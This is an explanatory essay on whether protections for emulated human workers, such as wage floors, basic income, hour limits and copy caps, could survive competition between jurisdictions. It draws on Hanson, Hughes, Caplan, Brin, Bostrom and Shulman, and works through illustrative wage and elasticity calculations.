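# Protecting Emulated Workers When Jurisdictions Compete

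## What is an emulated worker, and why might its pay fall to the cost of running it?

A whole brain emulation is hypothetical software that models a particular human brain in enough detail to think and act as that person would. If it could be built and run cheaply, it could hold a job, such as drafting contracts, writing code, or running a warehouse through a robotic body. An emulated worker (often called an "em" or "upload" in the literature) is an emulation that does such a job, for pay or under compulsion. These workers interest economists because anyone with spare hardware could copy one, and a worker who faces unlimited copies of a rival has very little bargaining power. Supply and demand would then tend to push pay down until it barely covers the cost of the computer. Proposed protections include minimum living standards, limits on copying and deletion, and guaranteed retirement, but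 a firm or country without any one of these protections may be able to sell the same work for less.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style very well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

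The science is a long way from emulating a human brain. No team has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The largest so far, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented in September 2026, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The largest human map covers about one cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems appeared to confirm that the company had "uploaded" a fruit fly, but as Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains, the walking and grooming were routines already present in the virtual body, and the brain model only switched them on.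 Neuroscientists at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* by getting a simulated fly body to walk with a model of a worm's wiring, after training the connection between the two. The nearest thing to a human-scale model is a 2024 run at Fudan University, which Schons describes in *Building Brains on a Computer*. It simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed, using 86 billion simplified neurons and wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan. Schons nonetheless thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same rough date, but this is hardly independent support, since one of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report.

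The case for protecting emulated workers assumes that a faithful emulation can be conscious and has interests of its own. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts this, and asked on the website Econlib in June 2016 why mere simulations would be conscious at all. The usual answer is that an emulation must act like the original, and therefore as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. This does not settle whether emulations are conscious, but it makes their treatment a political question either way.

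### Copying until the wage reaches the minimum

The standard account of emulated labor comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to whether more people like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. A copy that starts with no money could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages, as long as the remainder still covered the minimum. She therefore keeps agreeing to new copies. Each one adds another contract lawyer to the market and lowers the wage slightly, and she has a reason to stop only when the wage has fallen to her minimum.

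Most emulated lawyers might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but their refusal would not protect their own pay. A few willing lawyers are enough to push wages down, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. The wage for contract law then falls close to the lowest that any one capable emulation will accept. Many existing lawyers lose their jobs while the total number of lawyers rises, and a large fraction of the profession may be copies of one person.

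Hanson considers two limits on how far wages could fall. The first depends on values, since wages could drop so low that almost no capable emulation would think another copy worth making. The second is subsistence, the point at which a further cut would reduce productivity so much that the worker could not afford even the lower standard of living. Few people today would work at subsistence levels, so if values stayed fixed, wages would stop falling at the first limit. Hanson expects them to fall past it, because copies inherit their original's values almost exactly and lenders favor the candidates most likely to repay, which shifts the population towards people who value life even when it is hard. He does not predict the greatest possible poverty, because emulations that copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run, just as the reluctant ones would. He expects competition to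 eliminate spending that adds nothing to long-term productivity.

This outcome is called Malthusian after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Humans in rich countries have escaped it for a few centuries, partly because children take so long to raise and train. But an emulated population can grow as fast as factories can make hardware, and each copy is already trained.

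Hanson (2016) keeps this mechanism in his book *The Age of Em* and adds numbers. Once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs, he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. That is a loose bound, and where wages settle within it matters a good deal.

### The wage formula

Hanson gave the fullest short statement of the result in an interview before the book appeared, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* When manufacturers can make plenty of suitable computers quickly, he argued, the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three things:

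wage = hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + entry premium

The hardware term is the price of renting and running enough computer hardware for one brain. An emulation can run faster or slower than a biological human, and Hanson takes the cost to be proportional to speed, probably up to at least a million times above and below the human rate. An emulation at a thousand times human speed therefore needs a thousand times the hardware, but it experiences an hour in 3.6 seconds, so that hour costs the same. In this report, a subjective hour is an hour as the emulation experiences it, and one unit is the cost of the hardware, energy and cooling for one subjective hour.

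Copying lowers the training term because an employer can train one emulation, copy it, and divide the training cost among all the copies. The premium is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations competing for the same type of job. A single capable supplier would face no competition to push its price down, and a second would need to expect some reward for learning the trade and risking failure.

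This example applies the formula to invented numbers. The worker is on the job for 12 hours of each 24-hour subjective day, so the pay for each working hour has to cover two hours of hardware. Training costs 50,000 units. Each of the 1,000 copies works 5,000 paid hours before it retires, for a total of five million paid hours.

| Term | Calculation | Units per paid hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 24 hours run ÷ 12 hours paid | 2.00 |
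| Training | 50,000 ÷ 5,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Premium | assumed | 0.20 |
| Wage | sum | 2.21 |

If the employer had trained only one worker and made no copies, the training term would have been 10 units and the wage 12.2. Much of what a skilled human earns is a return on scarce training or scarce talent, and copying ends both kinds of scarcity. The book likewise concludes, in a passage that Econlib reprinted, that near-subsistence wages should eliminate most of the premiums that smarter or healthier workers now earn.

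An emulation that works eight hours and rests for sixteen uses three hours of hardware time per paid hour, while a copy that works the same eight hours and then ends uses only one. Hanson told io9 that a hardware saving of this size would make most emulated workers short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs". The use of spurs has a limit, because workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers, and what a spur learns is lost when it ends.

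### What a subsistence wage buys

Humans living at subsistence have usually been hungry, cold and ill, but emulations at subsistence need not be. Hanson says in the io9 interview that spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain, and that nobody living in them need ever feel physical pain or hunger. He adds in the book that poverty is less shameful where nearly everyone is poor than in a rich society.

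Virtual comforts cost little to provide, but the time to enjoy them is expensive. An hour on a virtual beach takes the same hardware as an hour of contract law at the same speed, and nobody pays for the hour on the beach. Competition therefore removes leisure. In the example above, a rival willing to rest ten hours a day instead of twelve needs about 1.7 units of hardware per paid hour instead of 2, and can charge less. Hanson expects emulated workers to be workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day.

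The worker also has little chance to build up savings. In the example, it keeps its premium of 0.2 units an hour for 12 hours, or 2.4 units a day. A day without work costs 24 units at normal speed, so it uses up ten days' savings. A lost client or a jump in energy prices could use up more. (An idle emulation could slow itself down to save money, which humans can't do.) The size of the margin matters a great deal, and it can vary widely among wages described as "near subsistence". In a review of the book, *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence, and takes Hanson to be hinting at the former. With the hours and costs used here, a worker at 50 percent saves enough for an idle day in two working days, while a worker at 1 percent needs about a hundred.

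Hanson tries to reassure readers by pointing out that almost all humans lived on subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replies on Econlib that telling this to a middle-class parent whose child is about to earn such a wage would make the parent feel worse. He seems right, since the history shows that people can live on such wages but not that they should be content with them.

### Objections to the baseline

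Caplan's more damaging criticism is that somebody has to choose to spare emulations pain. An owner who can inflict hunger and exhaustion on an emulation has a reason to use them, or the threat of them, as a motivator. Hanson anticipated this objection in the book, arguing that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, so it is probably not much use for that kind of work. Caplan replies on Econlib that today's employees can quit, and that where workers could not, as under Stalin, employers used terror freely, even on nuclear scientists. This is a good reply, because evidence from free workers does not carry over to captive ones. Hanson also argues that slavery yields little profit when wages are already near subsistence. That weakens the motive for enslaving an emulation, but it gives less reason for restraint to someone who already owns one and thinks fear would get more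 work out of it. Whether emulated poverty is comfortable therefore depends heavily on whether the worker has a legal right to leave.

Caplan also argues that employers would copy the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and that most of Hanson's picture of emulated social life is therefore wrong. Hanson's view of who would be copied is similar. His 1994 essay predicts that the population would descend from the few capable people with the most extreme values, those willing to work for the lowest wages. If anything, more docile workers would make his wage prediction more likely to hold. They would also be unlikely to campaign for protections, so others might have to.

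A commenter on the same post asked why anyone would pay emulations at all, or keep one running when it was not productive. Hanson answered that emulations cost money even if they are paid no wage, and that control is harder than it looks. Stockholders, for example, own public firms but often struggle to direct them. Another commenter suggested deleting self-awareness and keeping the intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that could be removed while leaving the rest working.

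The economy Hanson describes doubles about every month, and Caplan thinks that zoning, politics, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks rule out anything close to that. Caplan may well be right, but slower growth would not obviously keep pay above the running cost. If hardware is scarce and copying is nearly free, copies compete for the available machines, and the rent on a machine rises towards the value of the work that an emulation can do on it. Pay per hour and the running cost would both be higher, and the gain would go to whoever owned the computers. Hanson states two assumptions in the Econlib passage: that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves, and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. Pay would stay above the running cost if either assumption failed. The second might fail if all the copies of one person could bargain as a group.

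A last objection is that artificial intelligence may match humans at most tasks before emulations arrive. The 1994 essay explicitly considered the case where it does not. In the io9 interview, Hanson supported that premise with the impressions of veteran AI researchers, whose estimates implied that machines would need another two to four centuries to reach that level. AI has since progressed faster than they estimated. If other software can do a job for less than the running cost of an emulation, employers have no commercial reason to run the emulation. The baseline therefore applies only to work that emulations can still do at a competitive price when they arrive, which could be a much smaller share of the economy than Hanson supposed.

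### Why a jurisdiction's rules affect its position

When pay is already close to running cost, neither the worker nor a competitive employer has room to absorb the cost of a rule, so most of it passes into the price. Suppose one jurisdiction limits the worker in the example to eight paid hours a day. The hardware term rises from 2 units to 3, and the hourly wage rises from 2.21 to 3.21, an increase of 45 percent. Customers can buy identical work for less elsewhere. The employer can also move, and more easily than a factory owner could, because an emulation can be sent over an ordinary communication line.

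Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage could put the jurisdiction that enacts it at a disadvantage. If most places were slow and cautious, he said, the emulated economy would grow in the few that were not, which "would soon dominate the world." He argued in his 1994 essay that a ban without a world government or strong international agreements would only delay the day when some country goes ahead. He thinks some regulations could make a jurisdiction richer, such as intellectual property rules that encourage innovation or well-designed auctions for urban land and utilities, and he expects these to spread. A labor protection could spread in the same way if it raised output by more than it cost, but competition threatens protections that cost employers money without increasing output.

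## Could a minimum wage or a guaranteed living standard hold?

A minimum wage above running cost is the simplest protection of this kind. Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes had the first sustained argument about whether one could work, by email in March and April 2006. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes had called the future in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia", and Hanson answered him on the World Transhumanist Association's mailing list. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) is a lightly edited transcript of the exchange that ends with comments from both men, the novelist David Brin, and Giulio Prisco, who hoped to become an upload.

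Much of the debate is about whether Hughes read Hanson fairly. Hanson said that he was forecasting, and that economists usually model a lightly regulated case first, then compare possible regulations with it, counting the costs of monitoring, enforcement and evasion. His essay mostly stopped after the first step, and Hughes took its near-silence on regulation for hostility. In *Disagreement Case Study*, Hanson denied being hostile but allowed that writers often convey things without realizing it. The substantive question is how far a law could raise an emulated worker's pay before most of the jobs disappeared.

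### What Hughes proposed

Hughes supported transfers from rich to poor, including a basic income, a regular payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. He also proposed new labor laws that would stop anyone from working more than 50 hours a week and ban employers from using drugs or implants to make workers loyal. Collective bargaining laws would require every emulation to spend at least 30 percent of its processing on its own unpaid interests. He named minimum wages and safety laws as policies that already affect what human workers earn. He gave no figure for the minimum wage or the basic income, so their cost is hard to estimate.

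The proposals also answered Hanson's claim that competition would leave a population of those most willing to work for little. Hughes pointed out that employers already prefer people who work long hours, stay loyal and never organize, and argued that law can change which traits are profitable. If nobody may work 80 hours a week, being willing to do so no longer gets a worker copied. This seems right where the law applies, but workers willing to work those hours would still be copied in jurisdictions without such a limit.

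### How many jobs would a high wage leave?

Hanson replied that pay far above the cost of creating emulations would "prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing at all." Hughes asked why, in that case, population control was not the only way to raise human wages. Hanson said he knew about minimum wages and similar policies, but that if they raised pay a lot in this setting, they would themselves prevent most emulations from existing. Hughes accepted this and compared it to laws that sent children to school instead of factories, which removed a financial reason for having children.

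A simple demand curve gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that employment varies as the wage to the power of minus e:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (new wage ÷ old wage)^−e

Economists call e the elasticity of labor demand. It is roughly the percentage of jobs lost when the wage rises by 1 percent.

| e | Jobs left if the wage rises 50% | Jobs left if the wage rises tenfold | Total pay after the tenfold rise |
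|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 32% | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | 67% | 10% | unchanged |
| 2 | 44% | 1% | one-tenth as much |

Hanson's claim holds for a tenfold wage if e is 1 or more. If e is 0.5, about two-thirds of the jobs disappear, but the remaining workers together earn over three times what the whole workforce earned before, and a union might well accept that trade. A 50 percent rise eliminates far fewer jobs at each of these values. Hanson's claim was only about wages far above cost, so it does not rule out a modest floor.

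A human who loses a job to a minimum wage still exists, but most of the missing workers in Hanson's reply are copies that were never made. Hughes and Hanson disagreed about whether that is a loss. Hughes held that potential people have no rights. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives counts against high wages, though perhaps not decisively. Their disagreement matters less if the copies are made before the minimum wage takes effect. If a legislature raised the wage tenfold when a million copies already existed, and e were 1, 900,000 of them would lose the income that pays for their hardware, and Hughes would have as much reason as Hanson to object.

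### What makes e high or low

Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, gives a standard formula for a competitive industry in which doubling every input doubles output. Written so that e is positive, it is:

e = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is labor's share of costs, σ measures how easily firms can replace labor with other inputs, and η measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises. In contract law, lawyers' labor makes up nearly the whole cost, so s is close to 1 and e is close to η.

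The value of η depends heavily on how many jurisdictions adopt the floor. Suppose, in an invented case, that s is 0.6 and σ is 0.5. If every jurisdiction raises the wage, customers can only pay more or do without, so η might also be 0.5, which makes e 0.5. If one jurisdiction raises it alone, customers can buy identical work elsewhere. With η at 10, e becomes 6.2, and a 10 percent wage increase eliminates about 45 percent of that jurisdiction's jobs. A tenfold increase would leave fewer than one job in a million. Hanson's reply is therefore much stronger against a local floor than against a worldwide one.

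Even under a worldwide floor, e could be high if other software can do most of the same work, since σ would then be large. Angrist also lists the rule that e rises when employers can easily get more of the inputs that replace labor. This is a particular problem for emulations, because the software that replaces them could run on the computers they no longer use.

Evidence from human labor looks more encouraging for Hughes, but it applies only loosely here. Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch (2014), in *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand*, collected 1,334 estimates of e from 151 studies. The mean was 0.55, the median 0.42, and about 83 percent fell between 0 and 1. On the demand curve above, a tenfold wage rise would leave 28 percent of jobs at the mean and 38 percent at the median. But a tenfold rise is far outside the range in such studies, and human workers do not compete with exact copies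 of themselves. Only about 16 percent of the estimates cover the total response. The rest hold output constant, so they leave out the loss of customers to other places, which is the main danger for a single jurisdiction.

Lichter and colleagues also found that e is higher for low-skilled workers and over longer periods, and that it has risen over time, possibly because of technology and globalization. But they found signs that selective publication exaggerates the published estimates. Applying any single number from this literature to emulations would be unwise, but the direction of the differences mostly supports Hanson.

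Workers who can hold out together gain most when e is low. Angrist used the disruption of the Intifada to estimate Israeli demand for Palestinian day laborers in the 1980s and 1990s, and found that demand was surprisingly inelastic. That gave the laborers potential market power, although he notes that it did not last. For emulations, the collective bargaining that Hughes wanted would need to cover everyone willing to work for less, wherever they were.

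A minimum wage also need not destroy jobs in one standard case, where an employer has few rivals for its workers. Such an employer may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so it hires fewer people and pays them less than their work is worth. By Angrist's formula, if a 1 percent higher wage attracts 4 percent more workers, the last worker's output is worth 25 percent more than the wage. A minimum wage can take some of that gap from the employer and may even increase employment. Under free copying, however, an employer can get as many copies as it wants at the going rate, so the gap disappears. It could return where emulations cannot easily leave their employer, but a right to leave would address that more directly than a minimum wage.

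### A wage floor paid by employers

Employers would pay the higher wage first, and competition would lead them to pass most of it on to their customers. The law would also have to define an hour. If it sets the minimum wage per clock hour, an employer can cut the minimum for each subjective hour of work to a thousandth by running the worker a thousand times faster. Setting the minimum per subjective hour avoids this, but inspectors would then have to know how fast each worker had been running.

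A firm can avoid a minimum wage or guaranteed living standard by moving its workers to hardware abroad, or by closing its local office and buying the finished work from a foreign supplier. Fast workers who need constant contact with local colleagues or machines are harder to move, because a tenth-of-a-second delay on a long-distance line feels like 100 seconds to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. A single jurisdiction might therefore be able to sustain a floor somewhat above the foreign wage for such work. But the delay would not stop a whole team from moving together, and it offers almost no protection for work like contract drafting, which customers can buy anywhere.

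Hanson concluded that a high legal wage would require global governance to prevent "free wage zones", and Hughes agreed. Hanson also doubted that regulation could hold wages above about ten times their unregulated level, because the reward for evasion would grow with the gap. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, extends this worry to people secretly copying and enslaving emulations.

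### Rules on hours and conditions

Hughes's cap on hours would raise the cost of labor in the same way as the eight-hour limit considered earlier, but by more. Pay for 50 hours a week, rather than the 84 in the original example, would have to cover 168 units of hardware, so the hourly wage would rise from 2.21 to 3.57 units, or 62 percent. Customers would pay for the increase, as they would for a wage floor, and firms could avoid it by the same moves abroad.

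Employers can also avoid a weekly cap on hours without leaving the jurisdiction. A copy that ends after eight hours never comes near 50 hours in a week. The cap would therefore add to the savings that already favor short-lived copies over long-lived workers, presumably the opposite of what Hughes intended. His 30 percent rule is better in this respect because it would apply to a copy of any lifespan, although its cost depends on whether sleep counts as the worker's own time.

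Other rules might cost very little. A ban on loyalty drugs costs an employer only whatever output the drugs would have added, and pleasant virtual surroundings are cheap. A jurisdiction could probably keep such rules even if its neighbors didn't have them. The rules would still need enforcement. In his closing comment, Prisco argued that people practice slavery for profit whenever they can get away with it. He suggested that technology descended from digital rights management, the software that restricts the copying of films and music, might protect emulations from misuse, but he expected people to find ways around it.

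### An income paid from taxes

An income paid from taxes does not raise the employer's wage bill, at least if the tax does not fall on wages. Where pay barely covers running costs, workers have nothing to spare for a tax. With a 20 percent tax on pay, the example wage would have to rise from 2.21 to about 2.76 units, and work done abroad would escape the tax. A tax on hardware falls on its owners, who can install their next machines elsewhere. A government can more reliably tax land, which cannot move, and purchases by its own residents, which it can tax wherever the work was done. Those taxes could fund some payments in a single jurisdiction, but its land values and its residents' spending would limit the amount.

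Hanson suggested in 1994 that politicians who felt forced to act should tax emulations and copies rather than forbid them, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose out, by which he mainly meant displaced humans. He also hoped that people would own a share of the new economy through mutual funds before their wages fell. Hughes said he would welcome a plan to give everyone such shares, but he wanted something more universal than stock ownership. Shares would do little for a copy that starts life in debt for its own hardware, unless copies received them too.

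Brin liked the idea of a tax on rapid copying. He accepted that it might make the poorest emulations poorer, but thought it would favor emulations who invested heavily in a few offspring, as human parents do.

A basic income for emulations has a different problem, which is that it can lower their wages. Suppose a jurisdiction gives every resident emulation 12 units a day, half its running cost at normal speed. Spread over 12 paid hours, that is 1 unit an hour. If copying is free and new copies will accept the same total income as before, competition lowers the wage from 2.21 to 1.21 units an hour. The workers are no richer, and taxpayers subsidize whoever buys the work, including foreigners. The payment would still help a worker who lost a client or wanted to leave an employer, because it would continue to cover half the running cost.

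Such a jurisdiction would attract firms, but also a growing number of claimants. A fund of 24 million units a day can keep one million emulations running at normal speed. Ten million claimants would get 2.4 units each, enough for a tenth of normal speed. The fund could last only if the jurisdiction limited who could claim, since emulations can arrive from abroad as quickly as jobs can leave. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that redistribution could make a noticeable difference, because if a fast-running elite received half of all income, sharing it out might double what the others had. This is true for a fixed population, but with free copying the gain would last only until new copies absorbed it.

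### Who is poor when a clan has a million members?

Transfers from rich to poor also require a way to tell who is rich and who is poor. Hanson pointed out that a person in this economy could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied many times or only a few, which makes eight classes. Suppose that one copy clan has a million members, each with 2.4 units a day left after running costs, while another has ten members with 24 units each. Each member of the large clan has a tenth as much to spend, but the clan as a whole has 10,000 times as much. Redistribution would help the large clan if spare income were measured per individual, but the small one if it were measured per clan.

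Hanson added that, if possible lives count, the poorest of all are the emulations that regulation keeps from existing. In his view, humans would have far higher incomes than emulations but also much higher living costs, so some could be poorer relative to their needs. He asked whether society should hold it against these humans that they had declined to become emulations, which would cost less to support.

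Hughes first answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you, regardless of their number or instantiation." When Hanson pressed him, he admitted that deciding whether to treat a clan as one very rich individual or a huge number of very poor ones was a serious problem. He suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. On a simple reading, the million-member clan would have one vote in the first chamber and a million in the second, so it could not pass a transfer to itself on its own votes. This settles who would vote but does not settle how a tax office should count a clan, and Hughes said he did not know.

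Hanson leaned towards treating copies separately because they would soon diverge. Hughes agreed, except where copies remained so tightly networked that they never developed separate identities. Prisco doubted that these categories would last, since he expected minds to merge, split, and paste memories into one another. If copies do diverge, counting them individually seems the better rule, because a poor copy gets no help from a distant copy's savings. But as Hanson noted at the time, his 1994 tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich if copies are counted individually.

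Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Em Redistribution*, written while he was finishing his book, predicts net transfers in the other direction, from humans to emulations, if both belong to the same system. Aid might even require poor humans to become emulations, to save money. Hanson expects little redistribution between emulated cities, or from large clans to small ones, because people today almost never tax families for having many descendants. He thinks transfers between clans in the same city, based on their members' average income, are more likely, but they would be small because most wages would be close to subsistence.

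He also notes that big increases in top income tax rates have mostly followed wars in which over 2 percent of the population served. The top American rate rose from 15 to 67 percent in 1917, for example. He treats this as weak evidence that emulated cities would redistribute more if they fought large wars. Hughes, by contrast, hopes to achieve equality through democratic argument.

Brin was less sure that emulations should have any claim. He was willing to consider rights for them once their work had fed every "real child". On that view, transfers would go from emulations to humans until human needs were met, and the workers would have to wait for a guaranteed living standard. A reader of Overcoming Bias raised a more practical objection to the scheme, asking why a government strong enough to collect such taxes would not also limit how many emulations people could create.

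## Would copying have to be limited first?

A government that promised every emulation a comfortable income would probably have to limit copying too, and soon. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that a universal safety net such as a basic income would need rules on digital reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". They call all their propositions tentative, but this one is hard to dispute.

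Public money can pay for new copies just as wages can, so anything that lifts emulations above subsistence also increases their number. The extra income will last only if something limits either the number of copies or the number who can claim it.

### How quickly a fund runs out

Imagine a fund that starts by paying each emulation ten times its running cost. The fund doubles every four weeks, roughly the growth rate that Hanson expects for an emulated economy, but the population doubles every week. After t weeks:

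payment ÷ running cost = 10 × 2^(t/4) ÷ 2^t

| Week | Size of fund | Population | Payment (multiple of running cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2 | 5.95 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 4 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 8 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 32 | 0.74 |

The payment falls below the running cost after about 31 days. A fund ten times as large would last only another 31.

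Humans could dilute a fund in the same way, but it would take them decades. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. If a whole country did this, with 25-year generations and a fund growing at 2 percent a year, a payment that started at ten times subsistence would take nearly 60 years to fall to subsistence, which would give a legislature time to notice.

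The number of copies could not double every week for long, because factories have to build the machines that run them. Once hardware is scarce, though, rising rents absorb the payment just as they would absorb higher wages, so the fund in effect pays the owners of the computers.

A government could leave copying unrestricted but close the fund to copies that start after a certain date. This would protect earlier residents, but the newcomers, who would be the poorest emulations, would get nothing. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, conclude that keeping such a fund solvent requires some mix of restricting reproduction and treating beings of equal moral status unequally. They were mainly worried about humans, because an equal payment to everyone would fall below what a human needs to live.

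Copying can use up more than money. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, an essay on the Substack Meditations on Digital Minds, points out that protecting digital minds may not be cheap even if copying them is, so a state can guarantee the legal rights of only so many. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests, without endorsing the idea, that a right to continued existence might include access to energy. If that right did include energy, every new copy would add a claim on the power supply.

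### Who gains from a cap?

A cap on copies raises the price of their labor by making it scarce. Suppose the 1,000 copies in the original wage example are the only workers in their trade, and the law allows only 500. On the earlier demand curve, with an elasticity of 1, the hourly price of their work doubles from 2.21 to 4.42 units. An hour costs 2.22 units to supply, because fewer copies share the cost of training. The remaining 2.20 units of the price exist only because the law keeps other copies out.

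Over a 12-hour day the gap comes to 26.4 units, slightly more than a day without work costs. A worker who received all of it could take every second day off. Who does receive it depends on the design:

| Design | Who receives the 2.20 units |
|---|---|
| Cap, workers free to change employer | The 500 workers |
| Cap, workers owned by someone else | Their owners |
| Tradeable permits | Whoever is given the permits, or the treasury if it auctions them |
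| Tax on copies | The treasury, then whoever it pays |
| Compulsory endowment | The new copy, if nobody can take the money back |
| Reduced voting power | Nobody, since copies stay plentiful and the price stays at 2.21 |

A cap on copies could leave an owned worker worse off. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and run more productive ones on the same hardware. Without a cap, an owner can rent another machine and keep both the old worker and the new one as long as each covers its cost. An owner who has reached a cap must delete the old worker to add the new one, so the cap would also need limits on deletion.

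### What the law would have to count

Capping the number of emulations would not by itself limit the supply of labor, because one emulation running at a thousand times human speed does the work of a thousand running at human speed. Even free workers would speed up as long as another hour paid more than it cost, and the hourly wage would drift back towards 2.21, leaving a smaller population working faster for the same pay.

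The law could cap total subjective running time instead, so that a worker at double speed uses up the allowance twice as fast. Employers then couldn't get around the cap by speeding workers up, but they would have a reason to use short-lived copies. With an allowance of 24 subjective hours, an employer gets 12 hours of work from one worker who rests for half the day, or 24 from three copies that each work eight hours and then end. Limiting how often anyone may copy would favor long-lived workers, so a government might need both limits.

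*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) warns that it can be hard to say what counts as one individual, because the same hardware and software may serve many different roles. Emulations should be easier to count than most digital minds, at least until copies begin to merge, because each is a running model of one brain.

### Permits and taxes

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would presumably restrict how fast people reproduced, since otherwise a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. They mention allocating reproductive permits by quota as one option. They reason that if such a rule would be acceptable for humans with this ability, it may also be acceptable for digital minds with the same ability.

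If permits can be traded, firms can put the most productive workers in the available places. But when many potential copies compete for a permit, its holder can charge almost 26.4 units a day for it. A worker who doesn't own a permit then earns the higher wage but pays almost all of the difference to the holder, much as some taxi drivers rent a scarce license from its owner. Giving every existing emulation its own permit would avoid this at first, although a worker who lost a client might have to sell. Banning permit sales would protect that worker, but some places would stay with less productive workers.

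A tax of 2.20 units per paid hour would reduce the trade to the same 500 workers, and the money would go to the treasury. Hanson proposed in 1994 that such money go to displaced humans. Sending it to emulated workers instead would be hard. If the treasury divided it equally among all copies, each new copy would get back about what it paid, and the tax would no longer discourage copying. The treasury could pay only the emulations that existed on a given date, but later copies would then be supporting earlier ones. Hanson also warned that especially heavy taxes on emulations might be unwise, because sharply segregated groups are more likely to rebel.

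### An endowment for each copy

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover their offspring's needs. This requirement comes closest to giving the gain to the worker, and it reverses Hanson's baseline, in which a copy can start life in debt.

A bond that covers a year at normal speed would be 8,760 units. Spread over the example worker's 5,000 paid hours, the bond would add about 1.75 units an hour, so an employer who paid it would need to charge 3.96 instead of 2.21. For a copy that works eight hours and ends, the same bond would add 1,095 units an hour. A large fixed endowment would therefore eliminate most short-lived copies, and a flat tax per copy would have much the same effect.

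The weakness is that lenders or employers could recover the endowment. A lender could make the copy sign a debt equal to its endowment, or an employer could pay it less until the endowment ran out. If copying were otherwise unrestricted, competition would push new copies to accept such terms. A trustee could make this harder by releasing the money only when the worker could not cover its running cost, which would also give the worker something to live on if it left a bad employer. I expect most of the law's complexity would come from trying to protect the endowment.

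### Fewer votes for illegal copies

Copying also threatens elections, since whoever can pay for the most copies could win. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds were a large majority, they would control transfer payments and the property system under ordinary democratic rules. One remedy they mention is for a creator to share its vote with its copies, so that if someone made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman add that the law might give less political power to copies that come from illegal mass replication, even though they have the same moral status as anyone else.

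Limiting copies' voting power removes one motive for copying but leaves the commercial motive intact. It protects existing voters' influence but does not change wages. It also penalizes the copies, who did not choose to be created. Bostrom and Shulman worry elsewhere that one unusually compliant person could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass, and that its consent would not be a reliable safeguard. Such workers would need political influence more than most, so penalizing the creator seems fairer.

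### Are the prevented lives a loss?

In an argument with Hughes about population control, Hanson said that avoiding low wages would take controls on emulations "far more Draconian than those in China today", and asked whether Hughes was criticizing him for not endorsing them. He also thought that a limit on total numbers would not stop selection for people who accept low pay. All 500 places in the example could go to copies of the one person most willing to work for little. Preventing that would require a separate limit on copies per person.

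Hughes was willing to accept reproductive controls. He argued that reproductive rights have to be balanced against others, such as life and liberty, and that people with unlimited lifespans would eventually need limits on reproduction anyway. He also denied that merely possible people have rights, so in his view a limit would not violate any rights of theirs. Hanson, who counted the prevented lives as a loss, said he appreciated that others had created him and thought they had done a good thing.

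Hughes asked whether this led to the "repugnant conclusion", the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for an implication of the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare. If 500 people have lives worth 10 points each, their total is 5,000, while a million people with lives worth 0.01 points each have a total of 10,000. The total view therefore ranks the second population higher, although every life in it is barely worth living. Many philosophers treat this as a reason to reject the total view. Hanson said that the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him.

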